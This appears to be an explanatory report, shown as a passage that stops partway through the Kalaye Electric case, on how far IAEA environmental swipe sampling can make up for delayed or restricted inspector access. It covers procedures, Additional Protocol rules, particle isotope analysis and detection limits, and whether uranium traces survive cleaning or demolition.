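# How far environmental sampling makes up for brief or restricted access to a site

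## What environmental sampling is and what inspectors may do on a short visit

Environmental sampling means collecting dust, soil, water or plant matter and testing it for traces of nuclear material. Its main user is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states use nuclear material only as they have declared. IAEA inspectors mostly use the simplest method, which is to wipe a surface with a square of cotton cloth, called a swipe. A laboratory then searches the dust for microscopic particles of uranium and plutonium. These particles can stay in a building for years after the work that released them has stopped, so inspectors who get only a few hours inside may still learn about a period when they had no access. This is why people hope sampling will help when a state delays inspectors, restricts where they can go or shuts them out. How far it makes up for such restrictions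 depends on the conditions in each case.

### Declared material and undeclared work

Almost every state has a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, a treaty under which inspectors check its nuclear material. There were 191 such states at the end of June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). For decades the checking was a form of bookkeeping. *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a report to the US Congress from its Office of Technology Assessment, describes how inspectors measure the material a plant holds and the amount that flows through it, compare the figures with the operator's records, and watch critical areas with cameras. If a state diverts material to a weapon, the measurements should no longer match the records.

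Inspectors cannot find a plant by checking books in which it never appeared. Enrichment plants are one example. They raise the share of uranium-235 from the 0.7 percent in natural uranium to the 3 to 5 percent that most power reactors need, or to the far higher levels suited to a bomb. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that a state could build a secret enrichment plant right beside a declared one, and accountancy would miss it as long as the two exchanged no material. Before 1991 the IAEA did not verify that a state's declaration was complete. Its inspectors could not normally enter even the building next door to one they visited regularly. They had a right to request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but only as an extraordinary step, and the IAEA assumed that national intelligence services would uncover secret programmes.

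The IAEA takes gram-scale samples of nuclear material to test a state's accounts. Undeclared material and activities have no stated quantity to compare a measurement with, so the IAEA looks for signs of them in environmental samples such as swipes.

### How swipes came into use

The IAEA began using the method in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. According to the IAEA's *Swipe Check* (2017), inspectors at a bombed nuclear facility could not take conventional samples, so they wiped cotton towels over items in the wreckage. The towels picked up uranium of every grade from depleted (with less uranium-235 than natural uranium) to highly enriched.

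Concealment added to the difficulties caused by bombing. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, in the month between the end of the war and the first inspections, Iraq removed much of its most incriminating equipment, including calutrons (large electromagnetic machines that separate isotopes), and invented explanations for the rest. The first eight inspections in 1991 collected 464 samples of non-nuclear material: soil, vegetation, water, some concrete and steel, and smears from equipment and walls. Some samples contained uranium so depleted that only electromagnetic or laser separation could have produced it. No commercial plant used either technique, and experts took a while to accept that Iraq had revived the electromagnetic one, which the United States had dropped as inefficient after using it for the Hiroshima bomb. After three inspections, the samples and other evidence left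 Iraqi officials little choice but to admit the programme.

IAEA staff told the Office of Technology Assessment that sampling during routine inspections in the 1980s would easily have exposed Iraq's secret work, some of which was beside plants that inspectors already visited. The Office sensibly replied that a state that expects swipes will put such work somewhere else. Doing so would still have cost Iraq money and perhaps made the work visible in other ways.

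Iraq is good evidence that traces can survive bombing and a hurried clear-out. It is much weaker evidence about short or restricted visits, because inspectors there had advantages that a team with one afternoon in one building does not. The terms that ended the war let them into every nuclear facility, declared or suspected, and they returned repeatedly, using the first laboratory results to decide where to sample next.

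### One visit, from clothing check to laboratory

A swipe can pick up as little as a trillionth of a gram of uranium, so it can also pick up traces that inspectors brought with them. In Iraq, a scientist from a US national laboratory apparently left particles from his home laboratory at several sites, where other members of the inspection teams collected them as evidence. Much of the procedure that inspectors follow today is meant to prevent such contamination.

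Staff pack and seal the sampling kits in a clean room at the IAEA's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria. A kit holds two pairs of latex gloves, six to ten cotton swipes and a supply of zip-lock bags, and inspectors open it only at the spot they intend to sample. *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin* (Wagman, 2022) explains that inspectors swipe their own clothing before they start, so that analysts can account for any particles they brought in. They work in pairs, with one inspector touching the dirty swipes and the other handling the clean equipment.

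The cloth measures 10 by 10 centimetres, and a single wipe gathers millions of dust particles. Choosing the surface takes some skill. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Facilitating IAEA Verification Activities* (2014) gives as examples a vent grate, the top of a filing cabinet and the wall of a hot cell (a shielded chamber for handling radioactive material). The top of a filing cabinet is useful because people rarely clean it, even though nobody does nuclear work there. People, equipment and air currents carry particles out of the process area, and the Office of Technology Assessment reported that corridors and neighbouring rooms also collect enough of them to identify the work. Outdoors, inspectors can wipe window ledges and signs, or pick pine needles, whose sticky coating holds particles well.

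Inspectors usually take several swipes from one location. One stays at the facility as an archive sample, and some national authorities keep another, so both sides have something to retest if they later disagree about the result. The remaining swipes go into a bag and then into a second, sealed bag. The chain of custody, the unbroken record showing that the sample analysed is the sample taken, begins with that seal. After a check for radioactivity, inspectors carry most swipes back to Austria themselves, but the more radioactive ones need special packaging and shipping.

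At Seibersdorf, staff replace the labels so that the people analysing a swipe cannot know which country or site it came from. Staff then screen the swipe for radioactive elements, and information analysts assign at least two laboratories to examine samples in detail. The IAEA also includes blind control samples to test the laboratories. The laboratories either measure single particles, which usually takes a few days, or dissolve and measure the whole swipe, which takes three to four weeks on average. An inspector therefore leaves the site before the results arrive and cannot use them to pick a better surface on the same visit.

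The programme is modest. The IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear* reports that an official at the agency's General Conference in September 2021 put the total so far at about 15,000 samples, from more than 450 locations in 84 countries. Wagman reported that inspectors collected just over 470 samples in 2021 and that 16 outside laboratories analysed about four fifths of them. By mid-2025 the network had 26 qualified laboratories, including those working on ordinary nuclear material samples. The IAEA counted more than 3,000 inspections of all kinds in 2024, at more than 1,300 facilities. The sampling and inspection figures are from different years, but unless sampling has grown several times over since 2021, inspectors take no swipe samples on most inspections.

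### What the Additional Protocol allows

The IAEA decided that its existing agreements allowed it to take swipe samples at declared sites, but that going further required new legal authority. According to an IAEA brochure, the Agency's Board of Governors approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. This supplementary agreement widens what states must declare and where inspectors may go. States accept it individually, and by mid-2025 it was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements.

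The Protocol's main tool is complementary access, a short-notice visit outside the routine inspection schedule. The IAEA's *Strengthening measures* lists its purposes: to assure the absence of undeclared material and activities, to resolve questions or inconsistencies in a state's declarations, and to confirm that a facility reported as closed is closed. Each state signs its own version of the model text. Britain's, published as the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2018), keeps the model's main access rules but narrows some of them because Britain has nuclear weapons.

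Inspectors must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice of a visit, stating their reasons and the activities they plan. If they are already at a site for an inspection, or to check that a plant matches its declared design, they can ask to see any other place on that site with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The IAEA guide describes one such request, which inspectors handed over on the second morning of a visit to a research reactor before going into the waste treatment and storage buildings. The notice period can be longer for practical reasons. For example, inspectors need a charter flight to reach a uranium mine in one state because it is more than 100 kilometres from the nearest town.

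A state often has more warning than the formal notice period. Before visiting a site to resolve a question, the IAEA must give the state a chance to explain, unless it considers that the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. A government asked about a particular building can guess that a visit may follow.

The key provision for a suspected secret site is Article 5.c of the Foreign and Commonwealth Office text, which covers location-specific environmental sampling. It lets the IAEA specify any location, including one the state has never declared, and take samples there. This right has two limits that matter to anyone who wants to rely on swipes.

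The order of work depends on the type of location. At declared locations, inspectors may look around, use radiation detectors and take samples on the same visit. At locations under Article 5.c, where suspicion is greatest, they take samples first and may use visual observation and detectors only if the results do not settle the question. Results take days or weeks, so the fuller examination can require a second visit, and sampling may be the only measure inspectors use there.

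The other limit is a fallback clause, under which a state that is "unable to provide such access" must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA without delay "at adjacent locations or through other means". The article doesn't say how close an adjacent location must be or what counts as being unable to provide access. It offers no such alternative for places within declared nuclear facilities, so the duty to give access is weakest for places the state has not declared. Sampling nearby still has some value because particles travel far inside a working plant, but a swipe from a building across the road supports a weaker conclusion than one from the room in question.

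A state can also ask for managed access, which lets it shield sensitive things from inspectors. The Protocol allows this to stop the spread of information useful to weapon-makers, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. In practice, the host may fix the route through a site or have security staff review photographs before inspectors leave with them. The arrangement must still allow inspectors to do what they need to resolve their question, but the host and inspectors may well disagree about whether a particular route does so.

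Another article provides for wide-area sampling, in which inspectors would search a whole region for emissions. The IAEA may not request it until the Board has approved the method and its procedures.

These rights help only where the Protocol applies, and even the most sensitive laboratory depends on inspectors being on site to take swipe samples. Iran is the most important case here. Under complementary access from 2019 onwards, inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared Iranian locations, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, as the IAEA's Director General reminded the Board in June 2025. Iran stopped applying the Protocol in February 2021, and the short-notice rules lapsed there with it. Ordinary safeguards inspections continued for a time. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that attacks on its territory had made even normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially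 impracticable" (quoted in IAEA, 2026). Inspectors stopped all verification work in the country after 28 February 2026, according to the IAEA report quoted by the Institute for Science and International Security (2026).

### Five conditions for replacing lost access

A swipe makes up for lost access only if all of the following hold:

1. **Trace:** the work left nuclear material behind.
2. **Survival:** the traces were still there when inspectors arrived.
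3. **Reach:** inspectors got to surfaces that held them.
4. **Detection:** the laboratory could find the particles and characterise them, that is, establish what kind of material they are.
5. **Source:** analysts could tie the result to a particular activity at a particular place.

Few of the conditions in this list are specific to uranium. An inspector measuring power draw or heat at an AI data center would need some counterpart of each.

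Finding no uranium on the swipes is evidence against undeclared work at the site only to the extent that such work would have left traces that survived, that inspectors could reach and that the laboratory could detect. Some weapons work uses no nuclear material at all. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that sampling cannot detect even a complete reprocessing plant (one that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel) if nobody has yet run it. The host may have had time to scrub, rebuild or demolish, as was suspected at Parchin, an Iranian military complex that the IAEA waited years to sample. Managed access or the fallback clause may have kept inspectors out of the relevant rooms. The particles may also be too few or too small for isotopic analysis, which requires far more uranium than a laboratory needs to detect its presence.

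An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a site did or did not host undeclared work, and that a site without such work always yields clean swipes. If there was such work, detecting it takes four steps: the work left a trace, the trace survived, inspectors reached it, and analysis detected it. Suppose each step has an 80 percent chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The chance of detecting the work is then 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, and a clean result should lower the analyst's suspicion from 50 percent to about 37 percent. If each step had a 95 percent chance, a clean result should lower it to about 16 percent. But if the suspected work would have involved no nuclear material, one step is certain to fail, and suspicion should stay at 50 percent however many swipes come back clean.

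When the laboratory does find something, inspectors must work out what it is and where it came from. Natural uranium is everywhere; inspectors in Iraq found a building whose concrete contained 25 parts per million of it, close to the grade of minable ore. Plutonium can be fallout from old bomb tests. Uranium with altered isotopes is a sure sign that somebody processed it, but, as the Office of Technology Assessment cautioned, not necessarily near the spot where it turned up. It may have arrived on second-hand equipment or on somebody's shoes. Highly enriched particles throughout a plant that should only make reactor fuel come close to proving undeclared work there, because the plant is the likely source and its declared work cannot explain them. A few particles in an empty warehouse show that nuclear material, or something that had touched it, was once there. To learn who brought it, when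 and for what purpose, inspectors need records, interviews, satellite images or another visit, and a state that restricts access can withhold most of these too.

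## What a laboratory can read from a swipe

A laboratory can measure the isotopes in a single particle of uranium a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Analysts can use them to tell how enriched the uranium is, and often whether any of it has been in a reactor. The particle's age is much harder to establish, and nothing in the particle identifies the person who left it. Laboratories can also miss the one particle that matters, and the risk depends on the method of analysis.

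### From the whole swipe to a single particle

The first screening at Seibersdorf uses gamma and X-ray spectrometers, which, according to the IAEA, identify radioactive isotopes and the main chemical elements on the cloth without damaging it. Screening cannot show that a swipe is clean. The natural uranium in a particle one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) wide undergoes about four decays a year, far too few for a radiation detector to register. The IAEA has laboratories look for single particles on every sample, whatever the screening result, and often orders bulk analysis in parallel.

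For bulk analysis, a laboratory dissolves the whole swipe and feeds droplets of the solution into a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by mass. This gives the total amounts of uranium and plutonium on the cloth and their average isotopic composition. Bulk analysis is the more sensitive way to detect whether any nuclear material is present. It can reveal a trillionth of a gram (a picogram), which is about the amount of uranium in one particle 0.6 micrometres wide. Dissolving the swipe can take days and destroys the sample, so the laboratory needs another swipe to look for particles.

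Particle analysis begins with a search for particles of interest. A technician vacuums dust off the swipe onto a small carbon disc with a sticky coating. The most common instruments for the next step use secondary ion mass spectrometry (SIMS), in which a beam of oxygen ions strikes the disc and knocks atoms loose, some of them electrically charged. A magnet then sorts the charged atoms by mass. Large-geometry SIMS (LG-SIMS) is a bigger version that separates similar masses while losing fewer ions. Peres, Hedberg and colleagues, in *Nuclear safeguards applications using LG-SIMS with automated screening capabilities*, describe SIMS as the only technique that can both find a particle of interest and measure its isotopes.

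*Time-dependent hydride correction for accurate 240Pu/239Pu isotopic ratio measurements* (Fauré and Cornaton, 2025) describes how this works at the French Atomic Energy Commission, one of the IAEA's partner laboratories. Software sweeps the beam across squares half a millimetre on a side and maps where the uranium and plutonium ions come from. The analyst gets a list of particles with a rough estimate of each one's composition, chooses the interesting ones, and holds a beam about 700 times weaker on each for about ten minutes, or until the particle is used up.

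The search results depend partly on the software's settings. Fauré and Cornaton first searched for U-238 and ions of mass 240, but noted that this might miss highly enriched uranium, the material that worries inspectors most, because it contains little U-238. They recommend processing the same data again with U-235 included.

In the older alternative, fission-track thermal ionisation mass spectrometry (FT-TIMS), a laboratory places the particles against a plastic film and exposes them to slow neutrons from a reactor. Some U-235 atoms split, and the fragments leave tracks in the film that show where each particle is. Nearly all the atoms that split are U-235, so enriched particles leave more tracks. A technician then moves the chosen particle to a metal filament and heats it until its atoms come off as ions. In *Single Particle Uranium Analysis by Triple Quadrupole Time of Flight Mass Spectrometry*,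 Romero (2026) describes both methods as expensive and slow, and says the need for neutrons severely limits where FT-TIMS is available.

*Improved isotopic SIMS measurements of uranium particles* (Ranebo et al., 2009) reports that LG-SIMS had the advantage of a high ion yield but was weaker than the other method at detecting U-236 in enriched uranium.

A particle measurement takes a few days, but the IAEA waits much longer for a full result. Balsley, Humphrey and Baude (2024), in *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*, reported that environmental samples had doubled in a decade, from about 300 to 600 a year, while the number of laboratories had barely grown. Processing a sample took a month longer on average than in 2019, mostly because the partner laboratories were full. A new laboratory needs two to five years to qualify, so the delay will not end soon.

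### What one particle can yield

The number of atoms in a particle limits how precisely anyone can measure it. A sphere of uranium dioxide one micrometre in diameter has a volume of π/6 cubic micrometres, or 5.2 × 10⁻¹³ cubic centimetres. At a density of about 11 grams per cubic centimetre, it weighs about 5.7 picograms, of which 88 percent, or 5 picograms, is uranium. Dividing by the mass of a uranium atom gives 1.3 × 10¹⁰ uranium atoms.

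Suppose the instrument counts 1 percent of them. Atoms arrive at the detector at random, so a count of *n* has a statistical error of about √*n*, or 1/√*n* as a share of the count. For natural uranium the figures are:

| Isotope | Atoms in the particle | Atoms counted | Statistical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-238 | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 0.01% |
| U-235 | 9 × 10⁷ | 9 × 10⁵ | 0.1% |
| U-234 | 7 × 10⁵ | 7 × 10³ | 1.2% |
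| U-236 | about 1 | none | cannot be measured |

The assumed yield of 1 percent is realistic, and even slightly low. Ranebo and colleagues measured 1.2 percent on uranium oxide particles, and Fauré and Cornaton measured 1.37 ± 0.34 percent.

The errors in the table are the smallest possible. *Measurement of uranium-236 in particles by secondary ion mass spectrometry* (Simons and Fassett, 2017), a modelling study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that other problems, such as an unstable ion beam, begin to matter once the counting error falls below 1 percent. The real error for U-235 is therefore probably larger than 0.1 percent. The calculation also assumes a separate detector for each isotope. A single detector that switches between masses, as in the study's main model, spends an eighth of its time on U-235 and a quarter on U-234, which raises the errors to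 about 0.3 and 2.4 percent.

Particle size matters more than either of these. A particle 0.3 micrometres wide has about a thirty-seventh as many atoms as one 1 micrometre wide. With separate detectors, an analyst could still measure its U-235 to within about 0.6 percent and easily tell natural from enriched uranium. The error for U-234 would be about 7 percent, too large for many of the finer comparisons described below.

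### Why an average can hide a particle

Now put one such particle, enriched to 90 percent, on a swipe that also carries a microgram of natural uranium. The natural uranium outweighs it by about 200,000 to one. Bulk analysis gives the average:

(1 microgram × 0.72% + 0.000005 micrograms × 90%) ÷ 1.000005 micrograms ≈ 0.7205%

The U-235 share has risen from 0.7200 to 0.7205 percent, a relative change of less than 0.1 percent. Even a laboratory that could measure so small a shift could not tell whether it came from one particle of bomb-grade uranium or from 27 particles of the same size at 4 percent, an ordinary enrichment for reactor fuel. An analyst who finds the particle and measures it separately can tell the difference.

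*Secondary Ion Mass Spectral Imaging of Metals and Alloys*, a review, describes tests on two uranium dioxide pellets that had similar average compositions, but their isotopes were distributed differently inside. Secondary ion mass spectrometry (SIMS) showed that material from one pellet was a combination of low-enriched and depleted uranium.

The particle of interest can be hard to find, however. If the natural uranium in the example is also in one-micrometre particles, the analyst has to find one particle among roughly 200,000. Automated searches have worked at less extreme ratios. In a sample from an international nuclear forensics exercise, Fauré and Cornaton found 57 plutonium particles among 8,315 of uranium. A particle that is one in 200,000 is more than a thousand times rarer, and a laboratory that examines only part of the dust could well miss it. Bulk analysis remains useful when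 a trace of plutonium is spread so thinly across the swipe that no single particle stands out.

### What the isotopes mean

The U-235 share, the simplest of the signatures, shows whether uranium is natural, depleted or enriched, and to what degree. It does not show where the uranium was enriched or whether enrichment was meant to stop at that level. A particle at 20 percent may be finished research reactor fuel or material on its way to 90 percent.

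U-234 gives some evidence of how uranium was enriched. Centrifuges concentrate it somewhat faster than U-235 because it is lighter. Uranium enriched directly to 4 percent can therefore have a slightly different U-234 share from uranium enriched to 90 percent and then diluted to the same level. The share also varies between ore bodies, and the use of recycled uranium changes it further. Analysts can therefore use U-234 to rule out some explanations for a particle, but they can seldom narrow them to one.

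U-236 forms when U-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting. Ore contains so little of it that a one-micrometre particle of natural uranium has about one atom. A measurable amount means that the uranium has been exposed to a great many neutrons, usually in a reactor, or that it has mixed with uranium that had been. Enrichment plants have processed recycled uranium, and fresh uranium can pick up U-236 from the same equipment, so finding U-236 doesn't show that the state holding the uranium ever ran the reactor.

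U-232 is another artificial isotope. In *Gamma-spectrometric determination of 232U in uranium-bearing materials*, Zsigrai, Nguyen and Berlizov (2015) found that comparing its ratio to U-235 with the enrichment can distinguish between these two histories, uranium made from recycled material and uranium merely contaminated with it. However, they measured the gamma rays of whole items, and a particle that decays a few times a year is far too small for that method.

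Finding U-236 is much easier than showing that there is none. A U-235 atom that picks up a hydrogen atom in the instrument differs in mass from a U-236 atom by only one part in 38,000. LG-SIMS could separate the two only by giving up most of its signal, and a single tiny particle produces too little signal for that. Analysts instead use the amount of U-238 that has picked up hydrogen to estimate the false U-236 signal, then subtract it. A particle with more U-235 produces a larger false signal and has less U-238 to base the estimate on, so U-236 is hardest to check for in highly enriched uranium, the most alarming kind.

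Simons and Fassett calculated that for a 93 percent enriched particle about 0.9 micrometres wide, the smallest detectable U-236 share is between 0.002 and 0.007 percent under common conditions. Highly enriched uranium made from recycled reactor fuel typically contains more than 0.1 percent, so a laboratory can recognise it easily, but a small amount of recycled uranium mixed into other material could go undetected. The limit falls to 0.0001 percent, their benchmark for absence, only if the particle is more than 7.5 micrometres wide, and they thought an environmental sample was very unlikely to contain one that large. A report that a highly enriched particle "contains no U-236" should therefore state the detection limit.

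Plutonium particles can indicate how long the fuel was in the reactor. Longer irradiation turns more of the plutonium into Pu-240, which weapon designers prefer to avoid. Fauré and Cornaton's three weapon-grade samples had between 2 and 6 atoms of Pu-240 for every 100 of Pu-239, while their samples of mixed uranium-plutonium fuel had about 29. A low ratio is a sign of short irradiation, but it does not prove a weapons purpose, since an operator may remove fuel early for other reasons.

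Hydrogen distorts these measurements too. Without a correction, the result for the purest weapon-grade sample was 4.6 percent too high. Fauré and Cornaton observed that the hydrogen signal falls steadily as the beam erodes a particle. Small particles are used up early, while the signal is still strong, so a correction based on the ten-minute average is too weak for them. Correcting each moment of the measurement separately cut the error to 0.24 percent. Even so, five of the 45 mixed-fuel particles they measured disagreed with the reference values. They suspected an unexplained local rise in the hydrogen signal in three cases and uneven material in the other two. I think the IAEA should have consistent results from several particles before it accuses a state of anything.

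Lützenkirchen (2010), in *How To Find the Needle in a Hay Stack*, calls the isotopic composition of particles a fingerprint of a plant or process. It identifies a source only if analysts have a matching sample from somewhere else, as the IAEA did when it assessed the particles from Turquzabad.

### Chemistry, shape and age

Fluorine in a particle is a clue that the uranium went through conversion, the step that produces the gas enrichment plants use. Little or no fluorine is weaker evidence that the uranium did not go through conversion, because fuel makers remove fluorine when they turn the gas back into oxide or metal.

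A particle's shape can also point to the process that produced it. A smooth sphere suggests that the material once melted or condensed from a vapour, but plenty of ordinary industrial dust is spherical too. Donohue, Ciurapinski and colleagues (2008) took spheres 9 to 12 micrometres wide from swipes at a safeguarded nuclear facility and examined them under an electron microscope. They then had to consume one in a SIMS analysis to find out whether it contained any uranium.

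Age-dating would be the most valuable addition for inspectors who arrive years late. Uranium-234 decays slowly into thorium-230. Chemical purification removes the thorium, which then builds up again, so the ratio of the two gives the time since the last purification. But a one-micrometre particle of natural uranium produces only about two thorium-230 atoms a year. After 20 years it has about 40, and an instrument that counts 1 percent of them will probably detect none.

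Highly enriched uranium is more promising because it has much more U-234. With the share assumed in Simons and Fassett's model, a particle of the same size at 90 percent enrichment produces about 325 thorium atoms a year, or 6,500 in 20 years. If the instrument counts thorium as efficiently as uranium, it registers about 65 of them, with an error of 12 percent. That would date the purification to within about two and a half years. A particle three micrometres wide has 27 times as many atoms, which brings the error below 3 percent. Szakal, Simons and colleagues (2019), in *Advances in Age-Dating of Individual Uranium Particles*, modelled particles of one to three micrometres at ages up to 60 years, and their experiments agreed well with the model.

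The IAEA's public descriptions somewhat overstate how well laboratories can determine a particle's age. In 2021 it listed age among the things that particle analysis indicates, but in 2025 it reported that its laboratory and others were still developing the capability to date uranium particles. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists this capability among 17 top-priority needs. Even a perfect date would show when the uranium was purified, not when the particle arrived in the building.

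### False alarms and missed particles

Contamination is the most obvious source of a false alarm. The air in the Seibersdorf clean laboratory is filtered and pressurised, and staff go through air showers before they enter. Laboratories can also process blank swipes, which are unused cloths handled in the same way as the real ones, to check for contamination from the cloth or the laboratory. If the blank carries enriched uranium, a similar particle on the real swipe is weak evidence about the site. These controls do not address contamination that was already on the surface when the inspector wiped it.

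Chance also produces false alarms. Simons and Fassett put the risk of wrongly reporting U-236 at 1 percent for a reading right at the detection limit. But a laboratory may measure many particles, and if it applied that threshold to 100 particles with no U-236, it would expect one false report on average and have a 63 percent chance of at least one. Several particles with the same composition are therefore much better evidence than a single particle just above the limit, which is poor evidence by itself.

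A second laboratory guards against mistakes by the first, but its failure to find the same kind of particle does not refute the first result. If several swipes from one surface carry one enriched particle each on average, about 37 percent of them will carry none by chance alone. Two laboratories can therefore report different results for the same room and both be right. A government that disputes a finding may point to the clean swipe, so the number of particles matters as much as the number of laboratories.

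Besides sending out blind samples, the IAEA runs regular comparison exercises for its laboratories, but its 2025 report gives no scores. Published tests on known materials are encouraging. Simons and Fassett measured one highly enriched reference particle nine times and got an average U-236 share of 0.3320 percent, against a certified 0.3327 percent. In the pellet tests described above, three large-geometry instruments produced similar results. For the plutonium from the forensics exercise, Fauré and Cornaton's average was within 0.4 percent of the reference value. All of these analysts knew their material was nuclear, so the tests are better evidence that laboratories can measure such material accurately than that they can find a rare particle in ordinary dust.

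Suitable test particles are also scarce. Fauré and Cornaton knew of no commercial uranium-plutonium oxide standard with a certified composition for individual particles. The IAEA's 2026 list of priorities includes better quality control and certified reference materials for particle analysis.

### Faster searches and better measurements

Much of the work published in 2025 and 2026 tries to speed up the search. LCGC International (2025) interviewed scientists from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States about a method that measures thousands of particles within minutes. In single-particle methods like this, a laboratory suspends the particles in liquid and sprays them into a hot plasma, where each gives off a brief burst of ions. The Oak Ridge method could distinguish natural, depleted and low-enriched uranium, with a spread as low as 2 percent. This is much less precise than the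 best LG-SIMS measurement of U-235, and the plasma destroys the particle, so the laboratory cannot examine its shape or measure it again. The method looks most useful for choosing which samples to analyze with slower techniques.

Romero proposes a similar instrument at Pennsylvania State University, with an optional laser that vaporises particles one by one where they lie. He expects it to be faster and cheaper than current methods, but this has not yet been shown. *Development of a Flow-through Cell for Ultrasonic Extraction* describes a device that shakes particles loose with ultrasound and sends them straight into such an instrument. Its developers tested it on gold, tungsten and nickel as surrogates, so its performance on uranium from a dirty swipe is still unknown.

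*Development of correlated FIB-ToF-SIMS and SEM-AM methods* (2026) describes how researchers in Western Australia automated the search for particles with an electron microscope, then analysed the same particles with two kinds of SIMS. This gives an analyst the shape, accompanying elements and isotopes of a single particle, and the analyst can check whether all three fit the host's explanation.

Other improvements address the hydrogen problem. Simons and Fassett found that mounting particles on silicon instead of graphite cut the hydrogen signal about elevenfold and roughly halved the error in measuring a small amount of U-236. *Recent Advances in Uranium Particle Analyses by LG-SIMS* reports that using a beam of ozone ions lowered the detection limit on graphite. Both changes would make it easier to say that a particle has never been mixed with reactor uranium. But on Simons and Fassett's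 figures, silicon alone still falls nearly a hundredfold short of what is needed for a small, highly enriched particle.

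## Whether traces survive cleaning and demolition

U-238 has a half-life of 4.5 billion years, so uranium particles leave a site only if somebody removes them or wind or water carries them away. The IAEA calls cleaning, rebuilding, demolishing or scraping a site in a way that removes evidence "sanitization". Past cases suggest that cleaning and renovation often leave enough particles for inspectors to find. Razing a whole site can prevent detection much more effectively, even when inspectors arrive within months.

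### How particles spread and where they lodge

Almost any work with uranium sheds some dust. In The Fiji Times, Stephan Vogt, then head of the IAEA's Environmental Sample Laboratory, compared it to cooking, where something always splatters and a little of it stays stuck after cleaning. One microgram of uranium makes about 200,000 particles one micrometre wide, so a workshop that drills a few grams of metal can scatter a great many particles without losing enough metal to notice on a balance.

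The smallest particles travel furthest. In still air, a uranium dioxide particle one micrometre wide takes about two hours to fall three metres, while one ten micrometres wide takes about a minute and a half. In two hours, a ventilation system can carry the smaller particle into a duct, a neighbouring room or the open air. Small particles are also harder to dislodge, because a particle's weight falls with the cube of its diameter, while the forces that hold it to a surface fall roughly in proportion to the diameter.

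EWN, a German company that dismantles nuclear plants, distinguishes contamination on a surface from contamination that has penetrated it. It lists pumps, pipes, laboratory equipment, containers and ventilation channels among the things that pick up radioactive substances, and notes that liquids spread these substances further. Water from a contaminated floor, for example, carries some particles into the drains, while others stay in cracks in the concrete or in the joint between floor and wall.

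Washing leaves the surface in place, along with any material that has lodged in its cracks or soaked into it. Tearing out the floor, demolishing the building or scraping away the soil removes that material too. What remains on the site is material that had already spread beyond the part removed, plus any dust the demolition scattered. Inspectors may still find particles on the rubble and equipment, but they first have to find out where these were taken.

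After a demolition, inspectors may have little left to sample except soil and plants, and soil is a poor substitute for indoor dust. David Donohue, a scientist at the IAEA's clean laboratory, told the Taipei Times (2005) that soil contains too much organic material. Even outdoors, he preferred to sample dusty window sills and signs.

Soil also contains natural uranium. At a typical level of 3 parts per million, one gram of soil holds 3 micrograms, about 600,000 times as much as a one-micrometre particle. If the particle is enriched, analysts can identify it by its isotopes once the laboratory finds it. A particle of processed natural uranium has practically the same isotopes as the soil, so analysts must recognise it by its chemistry or shape.

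### Vogt's claim about cleaning

Vogt made a much stronger claim about nuclear traces in 2013: "You cannot get rid of them by cleaning." He added that nobody could dilute them enough to escape detection by his laboratory. The journalist Gareth Porter quoted both remarks in OpEdNews and attributed them to an interview, but did not say who had published it. In a milder statement on the IAEA website in 2017, Vogt said that a speck of dust remains however much people clean a kitchen, and that the same is true of a nuclear facility.

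Porter concluded from Vogt's remarks that no state can remove all traces of nuclear material from a site. He therefore called it dishonest to accuse Iran of sanitizing Parchin, a military complex that was altered before the IAEA took samples there. But Vogt was talking about cleaning, and a state can also demolish a building and remove the debris. Even if it only cleans the building or dilutes the particles with other dust, inspectors may miss what remains.

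The chance of missing contamination after a cleaning depends on how much was there to begin with. If one swipe of a heavily contaminated surface would have picked up 10,000 particles on average, and cleaning removes 99.9 percent of them, a swipe would still pick up 10 on average, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 22,000. On a lightly contaminated surface, where a swipe would have picked up 100 particles, the same cleaning leaves an average of 0.1 per swipe. Ten swipes would then have a 63 percent chance of picking up at least one particle, which the laboratory would still have to find. Vogt's claim is therefore convincing for a plant that processed uranium for years, but much less so for a room where somebody once handled a few grams.

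Evidence from a set of Iranian glove boxes (sealed cabinets with built-in gloves) supports Vogt. According to the IAEA (2004), Iran said that its scientists had separated plutonium in three of the boxes, which staff had dismantled in 1993 and reused for iodine production until 1999. Staff then took them apart again, decontaminated them and stored them. Samples from a box said to have been involved still contained plutonium, with a higher share of Pu-240 than the plutonium solution that Iran had shown inspectors. Iran attributed this plutonium to work on smoke detectors between 1982 and 1984. If so, traces had lasted about 20 years, through several moves and changes of use. But this was an easy test, because the inside of a glove box is one of the most contaminated places in a laboratory.

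### Kalaye Electric: particles found after a renovation

The best-known case of particles surviving a renovation is the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran. In February 2003 Iran told the IAEA that the workshop had made parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but that nobody had tested them with nuclear material. During a visit in March, officials kept inspectors out of one building, saying that it was used for storage and that they had no keys to it. In July they refused environmental sampling at the workshop.

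Inspectors finally took samples during a visit from 9 to 12 August, and saw that the workshop had changed considerably since March. Iranian officials said they were converting it from a storage facility to a laboratory. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (August 2003), the IAEA warned that these changes might affect the accuracy of the sampling.

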